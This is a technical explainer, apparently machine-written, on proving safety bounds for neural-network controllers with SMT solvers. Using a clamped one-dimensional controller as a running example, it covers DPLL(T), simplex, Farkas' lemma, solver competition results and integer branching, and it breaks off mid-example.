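# Verifying safety bounds of AI controllers with linear arithmetic solvers

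## What it means to verify a bound on a controller

A controller is a program or circuit that reads measurements of a physical system, called the plant, and chooses the next command for it. Cruise control, autopilots and insulin pumps all contain one. The controller and plant form a closed loop, because the controller bases each command on measurements of how the plant responded to the last one. Engineers set bounds on quantities in this loop. For example, a steering command must stay within what the motor can deliver, or a car must stay at least two metres from the one ahead. Verifying a bound means proving that it holds in every situation the loop can reach, including those nobody has tried.

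One way to prove a bound is to turn it into an arithmetic problem. An engineer combines the equations of the plant and the controller with the negation of the bound in one formula, and a solver searches for numbers that satisfy it. If none exist, the bound holds. Engineers check hardware and software in the same way. They began applying the method to controllers more often once neural networks started to replace hand-written control laws. A neural network is a function with many numerical weights set by training, and an inspector can learn almost nothing about how it will behave by reading them.

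In the usual notation, the state x lists the numbers that describe the plant at one moment, such as position and speed, and u is the command. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes the plant as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) and the controller as uₜ = π(xₜ), so the closed loop is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)), a single function applied at every step. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) starts from plants that are linear in state and command, and adds a disturbance for effects that the equations leave out. It assumes that the disturbance stays within a known interval but makes no assumption about how likely each value is, so a proof must hold for the worst disturbance at every step.

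### A clamped controller

A plant with a single number as its state is enough to show most of the method. Let x be a deviation from a target, for instance a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and let x′ be the deviation one time step later:

x′ = 1.2x − 0.5u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1

Without control, the deviation x grows by a fifth at every step. The controller counteracts this with a command u, which is x clamped to [−1, 1]. That is, u equals x within that range, 1 above it and −1 below it. The two bounds to check are |u| ≤ 1 for the command and |x| ≤ 2 for the deviation.

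This controller is also a very small neural network. In a ReLU network, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe it, each node computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant and applies the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output layer often omits the ReLU. Two such nodes reproduce the clamp:

u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

Below −1, both ReLUs are zero and u = −1. Between −1 and 1, only the ReLU of x + 1 is positive, so u = x + 1 − 1 = x. Above 1, both are positive, the two copies of x cancel, and u = 1. The identity is exact. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) expresses the same kind of limit on a network's command, also exactly, by nesting one ReLU inside another.

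### Searching for a violation

The bound |u| ≤ 1 is a claim about every real number x, and nobody can try them all. Its negation is easier to work with, because it claims only that some x breaks the bound. For the clamp, the negated question consists of these constraints:

p = ReLU(x + 1), q = ReLU(x − 1), u = p − q − 1, and either u > 1 or u < −1

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes such a combination of constraints and decides whether any values satisfy it. A theory fixes what the symbols mean, for example that x ranges over the real numbers and + is ordinary addition. In an example from *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Monniaux, 2016), no real x and y satisfy "x ≤ 0 or x + y ≤ 0" together with y ≥ 1 and x ≥ 1. Without the constraint x ≥ 1, x = 0 and y = 1 is a solution.

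For the clamp, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" because p − q always stays in the range from 0 to 2, and this result proves the bound. If the claimed bound were |u| ≤ 0.9, the formula would be satisfiable, and the solver would return values such as x = 0.95 with u = 0.95. Anyone could then run the controller on that x to see the violation. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) describes the same method for software in general, which encodes the artifact and the property together and yields either a proof or a counterexample. It also notes that networks are hard to verify this way because each ReLU adds an "or" to the formula, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

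### What testing leaves open

Unlike bound verification, most validation of safety-critical systems uses simulation to look for failures, which are any violations of the specified behaviour (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020).

The clamp example shows how sampling can miss a violation. Suppose the disturbance could reach 0.101 instead of 0.1. From x = 2, the next deviation could then be 2.4 − 0.5 + 0.101 = 2.001, just over the bound. A tester who draws x uniformly from [−2, 2] and w uniformly from [−0.101, 0.101] hits a violation about once in a million draws. The small size of the violating region does not affect whether a solver that works in exact arithmetic can find it. With the original limit of 0.1, the tester also finds no violations, but cannot tell from the samples that none exist.

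Random simulation can also miss violations in full-scale controllers. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 ReLU networks of 300 nodes each. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to prove that the networks contain no faulty behaviour. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. Where the two aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, a batch contained 0.07 near mid-air collisions on average, or about seven in 150 million runs. Their verifier usually found a violation in less than a minute on a large server. It works backwards from collisions through a version of the system that rounds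 its inputs to a grid, then replays each candidate collision on the original networks, and is not an SMT solver. In one of the cases it found, the aircraft carrying the system was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back.

Simulation has some advantages over a yes-or-no proof. It can run the actual code, handle sensor noise and erratic pilots, and estimate risk, which such a proof does not do. But simulation cannot establish that a controller will never violate a bound.

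### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false bound proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every question in the class it handles. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure for ReLU networks is sound and complete, assuming exact arithmetic. But completeness guarantees an answer only if the procedure has enough time. They also proved the problem NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. On one property, their tool timed out for 4 of the 45 networks.

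Many verifiers give up completeness to gain speed. They replace the original constraints with a relaxation, an easier set of constraints that admits every original solution and perhaps others. A crude relaxation of the clamp treats its two ReLUs as unrelated. For x between −2 and 2, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 3 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so u lies between −2 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove |u| ≤ 1, because the calculation ignores the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x. The verifier must then return "unknown", which is why Li and colleagues list three possible results for their tool: verified, falsified and unknown. Verifiers can recover completeness by splitting the problem into smaller pieces on which the relaxation is tighter. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) extend this strategy from single networks to closed loops, where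 they still regard scalability as the central obstacle.

How hard a question is depends on its theory, and different parts of a controller or plant call for different ones.

| Theory | What the constraints may contain | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Linear real arithmetic | Real variables, added together and multiplied by constants | ReLU networks (with case splits), linear plants |
| Linear integer arithmetic | The same, with whole-number variables | Counters, fixed-point code |
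| Polynomial arithmetic | Products and powers of variables | Air drag, a speed multiplied by a command |
| Arithmetic with sines and exponentials | Functions that no polynomial expresses exactly | Headings and angles, smooth activation functions |

### Three questions about one loop

"Is this controller within its bound?" can mean three things, and they need different formulas.

A solver can verify a bound on the controller's output without using the plant's equation. Researchers call this open-loop verification. For the clamp, the solver checks whether |u| ≤ 1 for every x. One ACAS Xu property of this kind requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

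Verifying a bound on the plant over a fixed number of steps requires the controller and plant equations and a set of starting states. For example, the property might be that a deviation starting anywhere in |x| ≤ 1 stays within |x| ≤ 2 for ten steps. The formula then contains ten copies of the controller and plant, with each copy's x′ used as the next copy's x, and ten separate disturbances. Akinwande and colleagues define safety over such a horizon to mean that every trajectory reaches a goal set at some step and none enters an unsafe set at any step. The clamp example uses only the second requirement, with |x| > 2 as the unsafe set.

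A bound with no time horizon must hold at every future step, so checking a finite number of copies of the closed loop cannot prove it. The proof instead needs an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains the starting states and that no step of the closed loop can leave. A solver can check a candidate set by searching for a single step that leads out of it. Monniaux describes the same method for loops in ordinary programs.

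Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. The clamp also keeps |u| ≤ 1 at x = 3, but the undisturbed plant still moves from there to 3.1. Similarly, proving that ten steps are safe does not prove that the eleventh is. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, attributes the difficulty with longer horizons to approximation errors that compound at each step, which prevent tools that propagate sets of states forward from giving a guarantee over an unbounded horizon.

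### From "unsatisfiable" to "safe"

A solver's answer is a statement about a formula. Getting from there to a statement about a machine takes an argument with five premises:

1. The property expresses what safety requires.
2. The plant model covers the real plant, so that whatever the real plant can do, the model can do too.
3. The formula covers the model and the controller, so that every behaviour of the two satisfies it once the negated bound is left out.
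4. The solver's answer is right.
5. The deployed code computes what the formula describes.

Together they imply that the real system cannot break the bound and that the bound is useful. Better solvers help mainly with the fourth.

A property can be too strict or too weak. Katz and colleagues checked whether the ACAS Xu networks ever rate "clear of conflict", the advisory to carry on as before, as the worst choice when the intruder is distant and slow. Their solver found violations in 35 networks. The property later proved too strict, since the behaviour was acceptable given that the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. A property that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and no counterexample reveals the mistake. The properties in that study covered which advisory a network gives, but not whether the aircraft stay apart, and Bak and Tran later found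 near mid-air collisions in the closed loop of the same prototype.

Those collisions also illustrate the premise about the plant. Bak and Tran assumed an intruder flying straight at constant speed, perfect sensors and instant compliance with every advisory, and they call several of these assumptions fairly strong. A counterexample found under such favourable assumptions still shows that the system can fail, but a safety proof that relies on them may not hold in practice, because real pilots react late and real intruders turn. In the clamp example, the plant model consists of three numbers, and raising one of them from 0.1 to 0.101 was enough to push a deviation of 2 past the bound.

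The formula must allow every behaviour the model allows, and it may allow more. Everett and colleagues rely on this when they compute a set larger than the set of states the loop can reach. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does the smaller one inside it. A formula that leaves out some of the model's behaviour can yield a false proof. For example, a mistaken constraint such as q < 0 for a ReLU output contradicts the other constraints, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every bound. Deleting the negated bound and running the solver again is a simple check for such contradictions. The solver should now return "satisfiable"; if it doesn't, the earlier result proved nothing about the bound.

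An "unsatisfiable" answer requires more trust in the solver than a "satisfiable" one, because only the latter comes with values that anyone can check by putting them into the formula. Monniaux considers a highly optimised solver likely to contain bugs and suggests that a simpler, independent program recheck its proofs. Katz and colleagues ran their solver in floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic of ordinary processors, for speed. They monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledge that these safeguards do not guarantee soundness.

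Rounding can also make the deployed code violate a bound that the solver correctly proved for the formula. The proof shows that |u| ≤ 1 for every real x, including distances from the lane centre that no vehicle would reach. Suppose a processor evaluates ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1 in standard 32-bit floating-point numbers at x = 16,777,218. Numbers of that size are two apart in this format, so x + 1 rounds up to 16,777,220 and x − 1 rounds down to 16,777,216. Their difference is 4, so the controller outputs u = 3.

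## Deciding linear constraints over the real numbers

A formula about a controller combines logic and arithmetic. The clamp shows both parts. Suppose an engineer asks whether one step of the closed loop can carry a deviation from inside the bound |x| ≤ 2 to outside it. These constraints always apply:

−2 ≤ x ≤ 2, −0.1 ≤ w ≤ 0.1, x′ = 1.2x − 0.5u + w

The controller adds a choice between its three branches:

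(x ≥ 1 and u = 1) or (−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and u = x) or (x ≤ −1 and u = −1)

The negated bound adds another choice:

x′ > 2 or x′ < −2

All of these constraints belong to linear real arithmetic. Choosing one branch of the controller and one side of the bound leaves a conjunction, a list of constraints that must all hold at once. The clamp has six conjunctions, so a solver could check each one. A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ conjunctions, so a solver needs a way to rule out many of them together.

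### Dividing the work

Most SMT solvers for linear arithmetic split the job between two programs, using a scheme called DPLL(T). DPLL is a search procedure for propositional logic, named after its inventors Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, and T is the theory that the solver adds to it.

The first program is a SAT engine. It treats every arithmetic constraint as a true-or-false symbol and ignores its meaning. It guesses a value for one symbol, works out which other values the formula then forces, and guesses again. The second program, the theory solver, takes the constraints that the engine has made true and decides whether any real numbers satisfy them all. If such numbers exist and the engine has satisfied the whole formula, they are a solution. If no such numbers exist, the theory solver returns a conflict, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together. The engine adds a learned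 clause to the formula requiring at least one constraint in the set to be false, then undoes some guesses and continues.

For the clamp, the engine might first choose the branch with u = 1 and the side x′ > 2. The theory solver finds that x′ > 2, u = 1, x ≤ 2 and w ≤ 0.1 cannot all hold. The last two always apply, so the learned clause stops the engine from combining x′ > 2 with u = 1 again. The engine then tries x′ < −2 with the same branch, which also fails because x ≥ 1 makes x′ at least 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6. In the middle branch, x′ equals 0.7x + w, which stays between −0.8 and 0.8 and so rules out both sides. The third branch mirrors the first. No combination remains, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no single step starting within |x| ≤ 2 ends outside it.

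The first conflict does not include x ≥ 1, although the engine had asserted it. Leaving out irrelevant constraints matters greatly in larger formulas. If a formula contains thirty further two-way choices unrelated to the conflict, a clause about only the four constraints above removes about a billion combinations, while a clause listing every asserted constraint removes just one. Dutertre and de Moura (2006), in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, call an explanation minimal if none of its proper subsets is contradictory. They report dramatic improvements in two of their earlier solvers, which produced minimal explanations, over a predecessor that did not.

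Their paper also specifies the operations a theory solver must offer the engine. Assert adds one constraint and may do only a quick test, so it can miss a contradiction. Check must be exact, returning "ok" only if the constraints asserted so far have a solution. Backtrack returns to an earlier consistent state. The optional Propagate operation reports constraints that follow from those already asserted, so the engine need not guess them. The engine can call Check before it has assigned every symbol. If the first few constraints contradict each other, it need not try assignments for the remaining symbols.

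### Fourier-Motzkin elimination

The theory solver still needs a method for deciding conjunctions of constraints. Fourier-Motzkin elimination, an old method, removes one variable at a time. It rewrites every constraint on the chosen variable as a lower or upper bound, then requires each lower bound to be no greater than each upper bound.

In the case u = 1, x′ exceeds 2 exactly when 1.2x + w exceeds 2.5. Combining w > 2.5 − 1.2x with w ≤ 0.1 eliminates w and gives 1.2x > 2.4. The other lower bound on w, −0.1, is below 0.1, so it adds no constraint on x. Combining 1.2x > 2.4 with x ≤ 2 (equivalently, 1.2x ≤ 2.4) then eliminates x and leaves 2.4 < 2.4. This is false, so the case has no solution.

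In Fourier-Motzkin elimination, the number of constraints can grow rapidly as variables are eliminated. Eliminating a variable with ten lower and ten upper bounds produces a hundred new constraints. If those split evenly into lower and upper bounds on the next variable, eliminating it produces 2,500, and another even split produces more than 1.5 million. Many of the new constraints are redundant, but finding them also takes work. Dutertre and de Moura wrote that the method explodes on many problems and that the simplex method is generally superior.

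### A simplex method for SMT solvers

George Dantzig developed the simplex method in the 1940s to find the best solution of a system of linear constraints, such as the cheapest production plan. A theory solver only has to find any solution, or prove that none exists. But it has to do this for thousands of closely related sets of constraints, because the SAT engine keeps adding and retracting constraints. Earlier SMT solvers added an equation to their simplex data for each new constraint and removed it when the engine backtracked, which was slow.

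Dutertre and de Moura avoid this by rewriting the formula once, before the search begins. They give every sum that appears in a constraint a name of its own. In the clamp case the sum 1.2x + w becomes y, and the constraint 1.2x + w > 2.5 becomes y > 2.5. What remains is a fixed set of equations together with bounds on single variables:

Ax = 0 and lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every variable xᵢ

Here x is the list of all variables, including the new names, and A is the matrix of coefficients. A missing bound counts as −∞ or +∞. The engine's choices change only the bounds, not the equations. Rewriting also means that a two-sided constraint such as 1 ≤ x + 3y ≤ 4 needs one extra variable, where the older solvers needed two. It also lets the solver eliminate any variable that never appears in a bound, which can shrink the matrix considerably.

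The solver keeps the equations in a tableau. Each row expresses one basic variable as a sum of multiples of the nonbasic variables. For the clamp case, the tableau has a single row, y = 1.2x + w, in which y is basic and x and w are nonbasic. The solver also stores a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations and keep the nonbasic variables within their bounds. The basic variables may violate their bounds, and the solver tries to correct these violations.

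The solver makes repairs using two operations. An update changes the value of a nonbasic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. A pivot swaps a basic variable with a nonbasic one by solving the basic variable's row for the nonbasic variable and substituting the result into the other rows. Pivoting rewrites the equations in the tableau without changing their solutions.

Check then repeats these steps, using a fixed order of the variables:

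1. Find the first basic variable that is out of bounds. If there is none, return "satisfiable" with the current values.
2. Suppose the variable is too low. Search its row for the first nonbasic variable that can raise it: one with a positive coefficient that is below its upper bound, or one with a negative coefficient that is above its lower bound. If the variable is too high, search for one that can lower it.
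3. If no such variable exists, return "unsatisfiable".
4. Otherwise pivot the two variables, set the one that was out of bounds to the bound it violated, recalculate the rest and return to step 1.

In step 3, the row proves the contradiction. Every nonbasic variable in it is already at the bound that helps most, so the basic variable has reached its largest or smallest possible value and still violates its bound.

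Step 4 can push another variable out of bounds, and a poor choice of pivots could return the solver to an earlier tableau repeatedly. Bland's rule, which takes the first eligible variable in a fixed order in both step 1 and step 2, prevents such cycles. The variables can be divided into basic and nonbasic ones in only finitely many ways, so a search that never cycles must end. Dutertre and de Moura prove that Check always terminates.

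### Strict inequalities

The negation of "x′ is at most 2" is the strict inequality x′ > 2, but the steps above work with non-strict bounds, which a variable may equal. Replacing y > 2.5 with either y ≥ 2.5 or y ≥ 2.5001 would change the question, and the second could miss a small violation.

Dutertre and de Moura use a symbol δ for a positive quantity smaller than any positive number that arises in the calculation. The constraint y > 2.5 becomes y ≥ 2.5 + δ, and y < 3 becomes y ≤ 3 − δ. The solver stores each value as a pair of rational numbers (c, k), which represents c + kδ. It adds pairs part by part and compares them by c first, then by k if the c values are equal. Thus 2.5 + δ is greater than 2.5 but less than 2.5001.

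The method relies on the lemma that a finite set of linear constraints with strict inequalities p > 0 has a solution exactly when, for some positive rational number δ, replacing every p > 0 with p ≥ δ leaves the set solvable. If the solver finds values containing δ, it can substitute a small enough positive number for δ and return ordinary rational values. If it finds none, the strict constraints have no solution.

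The same paper also rewrites t ≠ 0 as two strict inequalities, "t < 0 or t > 0". This gives the SAT engine another choice, but it replaced a special test that had taken up to 30% of one older solver's time on a few benchmarks. With the change, that solver solved six problems it had previously failed on.

### One case of the clamp, pivot by pivot

The case u = 1 asks whether these constraints have a solution:

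y = 1.2x + w, 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, −0.1 ≤ w ≤ 0.1, y ≥ 2.5 + δ

The variables are ordered x, w, y, and all start at zero. When x ≥ 1 is asserted, the solver updates x to 1, which makes y equal to 1.2. The bounds on w already hold. The value of y violates its bound, but y is basic, so the solver only records the bound and calls Check.

| Stage | Tableau row | x | w | y | Out of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
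| Start of Check | y = 1.2x + w | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | y, too low |
| After the first pivot | x = (5/6)y − (5/6)w | 25/12 + (5/6)δ | 0 | 2.5 + δ | x, too high |
| After the second pivot | w = y − 1.2x | 2 | 0.1 + δ | 2.5 + δ | w, too high |

At the start, y must rise by 1.3 + δ. Either x or w could raise it, and x comes first in the order, so the solver pivots y with x and sets y to 2.5 + δ. The equation then requires x to be about 2.083, above its upper bound of 2.

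In the new row, decreasing y or increasing w lowers x. y is already at its lower bound, but w can still rise from 0 towards its upper bound of 0.1, so the solver pivots x with w and sets x to 2. This requires w to equal 2.5 + δ − 2.4 = 0.1 + δ, which exceeds its upper bound by δ.

In the last row, w can fall only if y falls or x rises, but y is at its lower bound and x is at its upper bound. Check therefore returns "unsatisfiable", with the constraints y > 2.5, x ≤ 2 and w ≤ 0.1 as the explanation.

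The coefficients in that row also show how to derive the contradiction. Multiply y > 2.5 by 1, x ≤ 2 by 1.2 and w ≤ 0.1 by 1, and write each result with the variable on the left:

−y < −2.5

1.2x ≤ 2.4

w ≤ 0.1

Adding them gives 1.2x + w − y < 0. Since y = 1.2x + w, the left side is zero and the inequality reduces to 0 < 0, which is false. Anyone can check this by hand without knowing which pivots led to it.

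This conflict exists only because the inequality is strict. With y ≥ 2.5, the same sum would give 0 ≤ 0, which is not a conflict. The two pivots would end at x = 2, w = 0.1 and y = 2.5, all within bounds, and the solver would return "satisfiable". These values describe a deviation of 2 that stays at 2 under the worst disturbance, which reaches the safety bound without exceeding it. An engineer who writes the negated bound as x′ ≥ 2 would therefore get a counterexample that does not violate the safety bound.

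Raising the disturbance limit to 0.101 also changes the answer. The second pivot again ends with w = 0.1 + δ, which is now within the limit. Any δ up to 0.001 gives a real violation, and δ = 0.001 gives the deviation of 2.001 calculated earlier. Because there is no margin between a proof and a counterexample, rounding could change the result, so the solver uses exact rational numbers. Faster versions that use floating-point numbers need extra safeguards.

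### Farkas' lemma

The multipliers 1, 1.2 and 1 were not a lucky find. A theorem that the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas published in 1902 guarantees that every contradictory conjunction of linear constraints has such a list. For inequalities written as Ax ≤ b, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some real x satisfies Ax ≤ b.
- There is a list of multipliers λ ≥ 0 with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

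In the second statement, the variables cancel when the multiplied inequalities are added, leaving 0 ≤ c for some negative number c. No values of the variables can satisfy inequalities that add up to this, so the two statements cannot both be true. The main content of the lemma is that one of them is always true. A similar result covers strict inequalities, where the sum can also be the contradiction 0 < 0, provided that at least one strict inequality has a positive multiplier. Equations may have multipliers of either sign, because each is equivalent to two opposite inequalities.

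Fourier-Motzkin elimination shows why the multipliers must exist. Each constraint it produces is a sum of two earlier constraints with positive multipliers. After it eliminates every variable, only comparisons between numbers remain, and if the original constraints have no solution, one of these comparisons is false. Tracing the false comparison back through the sums gives the multipliers. In the clamp case, 2.4 < 2.4 came from adding 1.2x + w > 2.5, w ≤ 0.1 and x ≤ 2 with multipliers 1, 1 and 1.2, the same ones that simplex found.

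Simplex reads the list from the row where it gets stuck. The violated bound has multiplier 1, and the multiplier of each other bound in the explanation is the absolute value of its variable's coefficient in that row. The same row therefore provides both the explanation for the SAT engine and the infeasibility proof for a human or a checking program. The multipliers prove the infeasibility of only one conjunction at a time, so a proof for the entire clamp formula also has to show that the six learned clauses leave the engine no combination to try.

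### Backtracking and propagation

When the engine retracts y > 2.5, the theory solver restores the old bound on y, which it saved on a stack. It does not need to undo the two pivots, because they did not change the tableau's solutions. It resets the variables to their values from the last successful Check. Those values satisfied all the constraints asserted at that time, so they also satisfy any smaller set left after further backtracking. Dutertre and de Moura stress this saving because a search backtracks very often, and in older solvers each retraction could require a pivot.

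Their solver also derives consequences that it can find with little computation. Once x ≥ 1 is asserted, for example, x ≥ 0 must be true and x ≤ 0.5 must be false, so the engine can set both without guessing. A second technique, which they call bound refinement, calculates a range for one variable in an equation from the ranges of the others. In the clamp case, x ≤ 2 and w ≤ 0.1 imply y ≤ 1.2 · 2 + 0.1 = 2.5. A solver that tries this first can set y > 2.5 to false before it pivots at all.

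Bound refinement is generally weaker than simplex because it processes one equation at a time and treats the variables in it as unrelated. The crude relaxation of the clamp, which could only place u between −2 and 2, failed for the same reason. A solver could find every consequence by using full simplex calculations, but Dutertre and de Moura found that this took too much computation. In tests with one of their earlier solvers on real-arithmetic benchmarks, fast but incomplete propagation clearly outperformed both complete propagation and no propagation.

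### How long it takes

The simplex method of 2006 spread quickly. *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* (King, Barrett and Dutertre, 2013) described it as the core of linear reasoning in nearly every leading SMT solver. Katz and colleagues also built their ReLU procedure by extending the simplex method.

Bland's rule guarantees termination, but King and Barrett report that it converges very slowly on problems that need many pivots. In practice, solvers usually choose the eligible nonbasic variable that appears in the fewest rows, which works well but could cycle. They therefore count their pivots and switch to Bland's rule after a fixed number, so they remain complete.

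A deeper weakness of the standard method is that each pivot repairs one variable but may push others further out of bounds, so the solver has no overall measure of progress. King and Barrett's alternative adds up the amounts by which all variables violate their bounds and chooses pivots that reduce this sum. As long as the sum keeps falling, the solver cannot return to an earlier state. Their method performed about as well as the standard one on many problems and noticeably better on some that required many pivots. They also changed the standard method to search every row for a contradiction after each pivot, instead of only the row it was about to repair. This made their solver, CVC4, 46% faster on a library of real-arithmetic benchmarks.

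Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method decides a conjunction of linear constraints over the reals in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Simplex has no such guarantee with the pivot rules described here, and researchers have constructed examples on which Bland's rule takes exponentially many pivots. Solvers still use simplex because such examples are rare in practice and because simplex can resume from its previous tableau after a small change to the bounds.

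Allowing "or" makes the problem NP-complete. It is at least as hard as propositional satisfiability, because a formula can use constraints such as x ≥ 1 as true-or-false symbols. It is in NP because, given the right choice for every "or", a program can check the remaining conjunction in polynomial time. "Unsatisfiable" is the difficult answer for a verifier to reach, because it must rule out every set of choices, while a single satisfiable set is enough to show a violation.

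### Results on benchmarks

Dutertre and de Moura tested their solver on problems from the standard benchmark library, with a limit of one hour per problem. The collection included integer problems and problems that constrain only differences between variables. The new solver decided 1,281 of the 1,343 problems. Yices, an earlier solver from the same group, decided 1,114, and CVC Lite, which used Fourier-Motzkin elimination, decided 571. The solvers differed in more than their arithmetic, so the gap does not measure the advantage of simplex alone.

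Since 2005 an annual competition, SMT-COMP, has compared solvers on shared benchmarks. It groups problems by theory and uses the name QF_LRA for linear real arithmetic without quantifiers, that is, without "for all" or "there exists" inside the formula. In the single-query track, each solver reads one formula and must decide whether it is satisfiable. SMT-COMP's *QF_LRA (Single Query Track)* (2024) lists these results for 595 benchmarks and a limit of 20 minutes each:

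| Solver | Solved | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Solved within 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSMT | 574 | 327 | 247 | 470 |
| cvc5 | 552 | 312 | 240 | 365 |
| Z3-alpha | 550 | 315 | 235 | 392 |
| Yices2 | 549 | 316 | 233 | 458 |
| SMTInterpol | 516 | 307 | 209 | 314 |

Unsatisfiable problems matter most for safety proofs. OpenSMT decided 247 of the 253 unsatisfiable problems, or about 98%. None of the five solvers received an error penalty, which is some evidence that their answers are correct, but weaker evidence than a checked proof for each answer.

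SMT-COMP's model-validation track contains only satisfiable problems and requires the solver to return values for the variables, which the organisers check. In *QF_LRA (Model Validation Track)* (2025), OpenSMT solved 483 of 497 problems, Yices2 482, SMTInterpol 445 and cvc5 366. These figures measure how well solvers find violations, not their ability to prove a bound.

Success rates also depend heavily on which problems the organisers select. For a related theory that adds functions with no fixed meaning, Yices2 solved 539 of 541 problems in SMT-COMP's *QF_UFLRA (Single Query Track)* (2025). Selection rules also change from year to year. The 2025 competition used 9.98 years of processor time, and Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, reduced the number of benchmarks to keep the 2026 competition manageable.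 A score of 96% therefore does not estimate the chance that a solver will decide a particular controller's formula.

More hardware does not always make a hard problem solvable either. SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_LRA logic in the Parallel Track* (2025) lists SMTS as the best entrant in this track, which lets a solver use many processors at once. SMTS used about 124 seconds of processor time per second of elapsed time and solved 21 of 38 problems within the 20-minute limit, only eight of them by proving unsatisfiability.

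## Integer constraints and fixed-point controllers

Much of the arithmetic inside a controller uses whole numbers. A sensor's converter turns a voltage into one of, say, 4,096 codes. The software counts missed readings and switches between numbered modes such as cruising and braking. Cheap processors often use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as whole numbers with an agreed scale. Engineers also quantise neural networks, replacing each weight with a nearby value that fits in a few bits.

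Linear constraints can describe most of this if the solver can require a variable to be an integer. For example, a sensor that reports a deviation x in steps of 1/256 and rounds down returns the integer k that satisfies k ≤ 256x < k + 1. *Effective Algorithms for the Satisfiability of Quantifier-Free Formulas* (King, 2014) uses the same pair of inequalities for rounding down in general. Because x is real and k is an integer, a formula for a closed loop usually mixes real and integer variables.

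Simplex treats integer variables as reals, so it may return k = 0.5 for an integer k. If it finds no real solution, there is no integer solution either, and the solver can reuse the explanation unchanged. If it returns whole values for all the integer variables, the solution also satisfies the integer constraints. The difficult case is a real solution in which at least one integer variable has a fractional value.

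### Branching without end

The constraint 1 ≤ 3p − 3q ≤ 2 has real solutions, such as p = 1/3 and q = 0, but no integer solutions, because 3p − 3q is a multiple of three whenever p and q are integers.

When the solver finds a fractional value for an integer variable, such as p = 1/3, the standard next step is branch and bound. The solver splits the problem into two cases, p ≤ 0 and p ≥ 1, and runs simplex on each. This rules out the values between 0 and 1 without excluding any integers.

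In the half with p ≥ 1, the constraint forces q to be at least 1/3, so the solver splits on q. The case q ≤ 0 has no real solution. The case q ≥ 1 forces p to be at least 4/3, so the solver splits on p again, and the case p ≥ 2 is the original problem shifted up by one. Each split rules out one case but leaves another open, so the splitting never ends. Hackage's *branch and bound loop*, an undated problem file that credits the example to Dutertre and de Moura, reports that the optimiser GLPK loops on it, while the optimisers Gurobi and SCIP solve it.

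The solver can also run forever on satisfiable problems. King gives the constraint −20x + 2y + 3z ≥ 1, which x = 0, y = 1, z = 0 satisfies. If simplex keeps the left side at exactly 1 and the solver always tries the branch with larger values first, x and y grow without bound and the solver never reaches that solution.

Branching always terminates when the variables are bounded, but it can take many steps. If p and q are 8-bit codes from 0 to 255, the sequence of splits above ends after 510 steps. With 32-bit codes, it takes more than eight billion steps.

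In theory, a solver can always add limits on the variables. King cites a theorem by Christos Papadimitriou about m equations over n non-negative integer variables, in which no number exceeds a in absolute value. If the equations have a solution, they have one in which no variable exceeds n(ma)²ᵐ⁺¹. For ten equations, twenty variables and numbers up to 307, this limit is about 3 × 10⁷⁴. *Linear Integer Arithmetic Revisited* (2015) describes branch and bound with such limits as complete, but the search space as too large to explore in reasonable time.

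### Divisibility and cutting planes

A divisibility test shows that the example has no integer solution. Dividing 1 ≤ 3p − 3q ≤ 2 by three gives 1/3 ≤ p − q ≤ 2/3. Since p − q is an integer, the solver can round the lower bound up to 1 and the upper bound down to 0, which is a contradiction. The test is simpler for an equation, which has no integer solution if the greatest common divisor of its coefficients does not divide the constant.

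Equations that pass the test individually can fail it when combined. The equations x + y = 2a and x − y = 2b + 1 both pass, but their sum, 2x = 2a + 2b + 1, requires an even number to equal an odd one. Solvers therefore often eliminate variables from the equations before applying the test.

The rounded constraints are examples of cutting planes, or cuts: constraints that every integer solution satisfies but some real solutions do not. Ralph Gomory found a way to derive cuts from the simplex tableau. King illustrates it with these constraints:

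x + y ≥ 1, x − y ≥ 0, 4x − y ≤ 2

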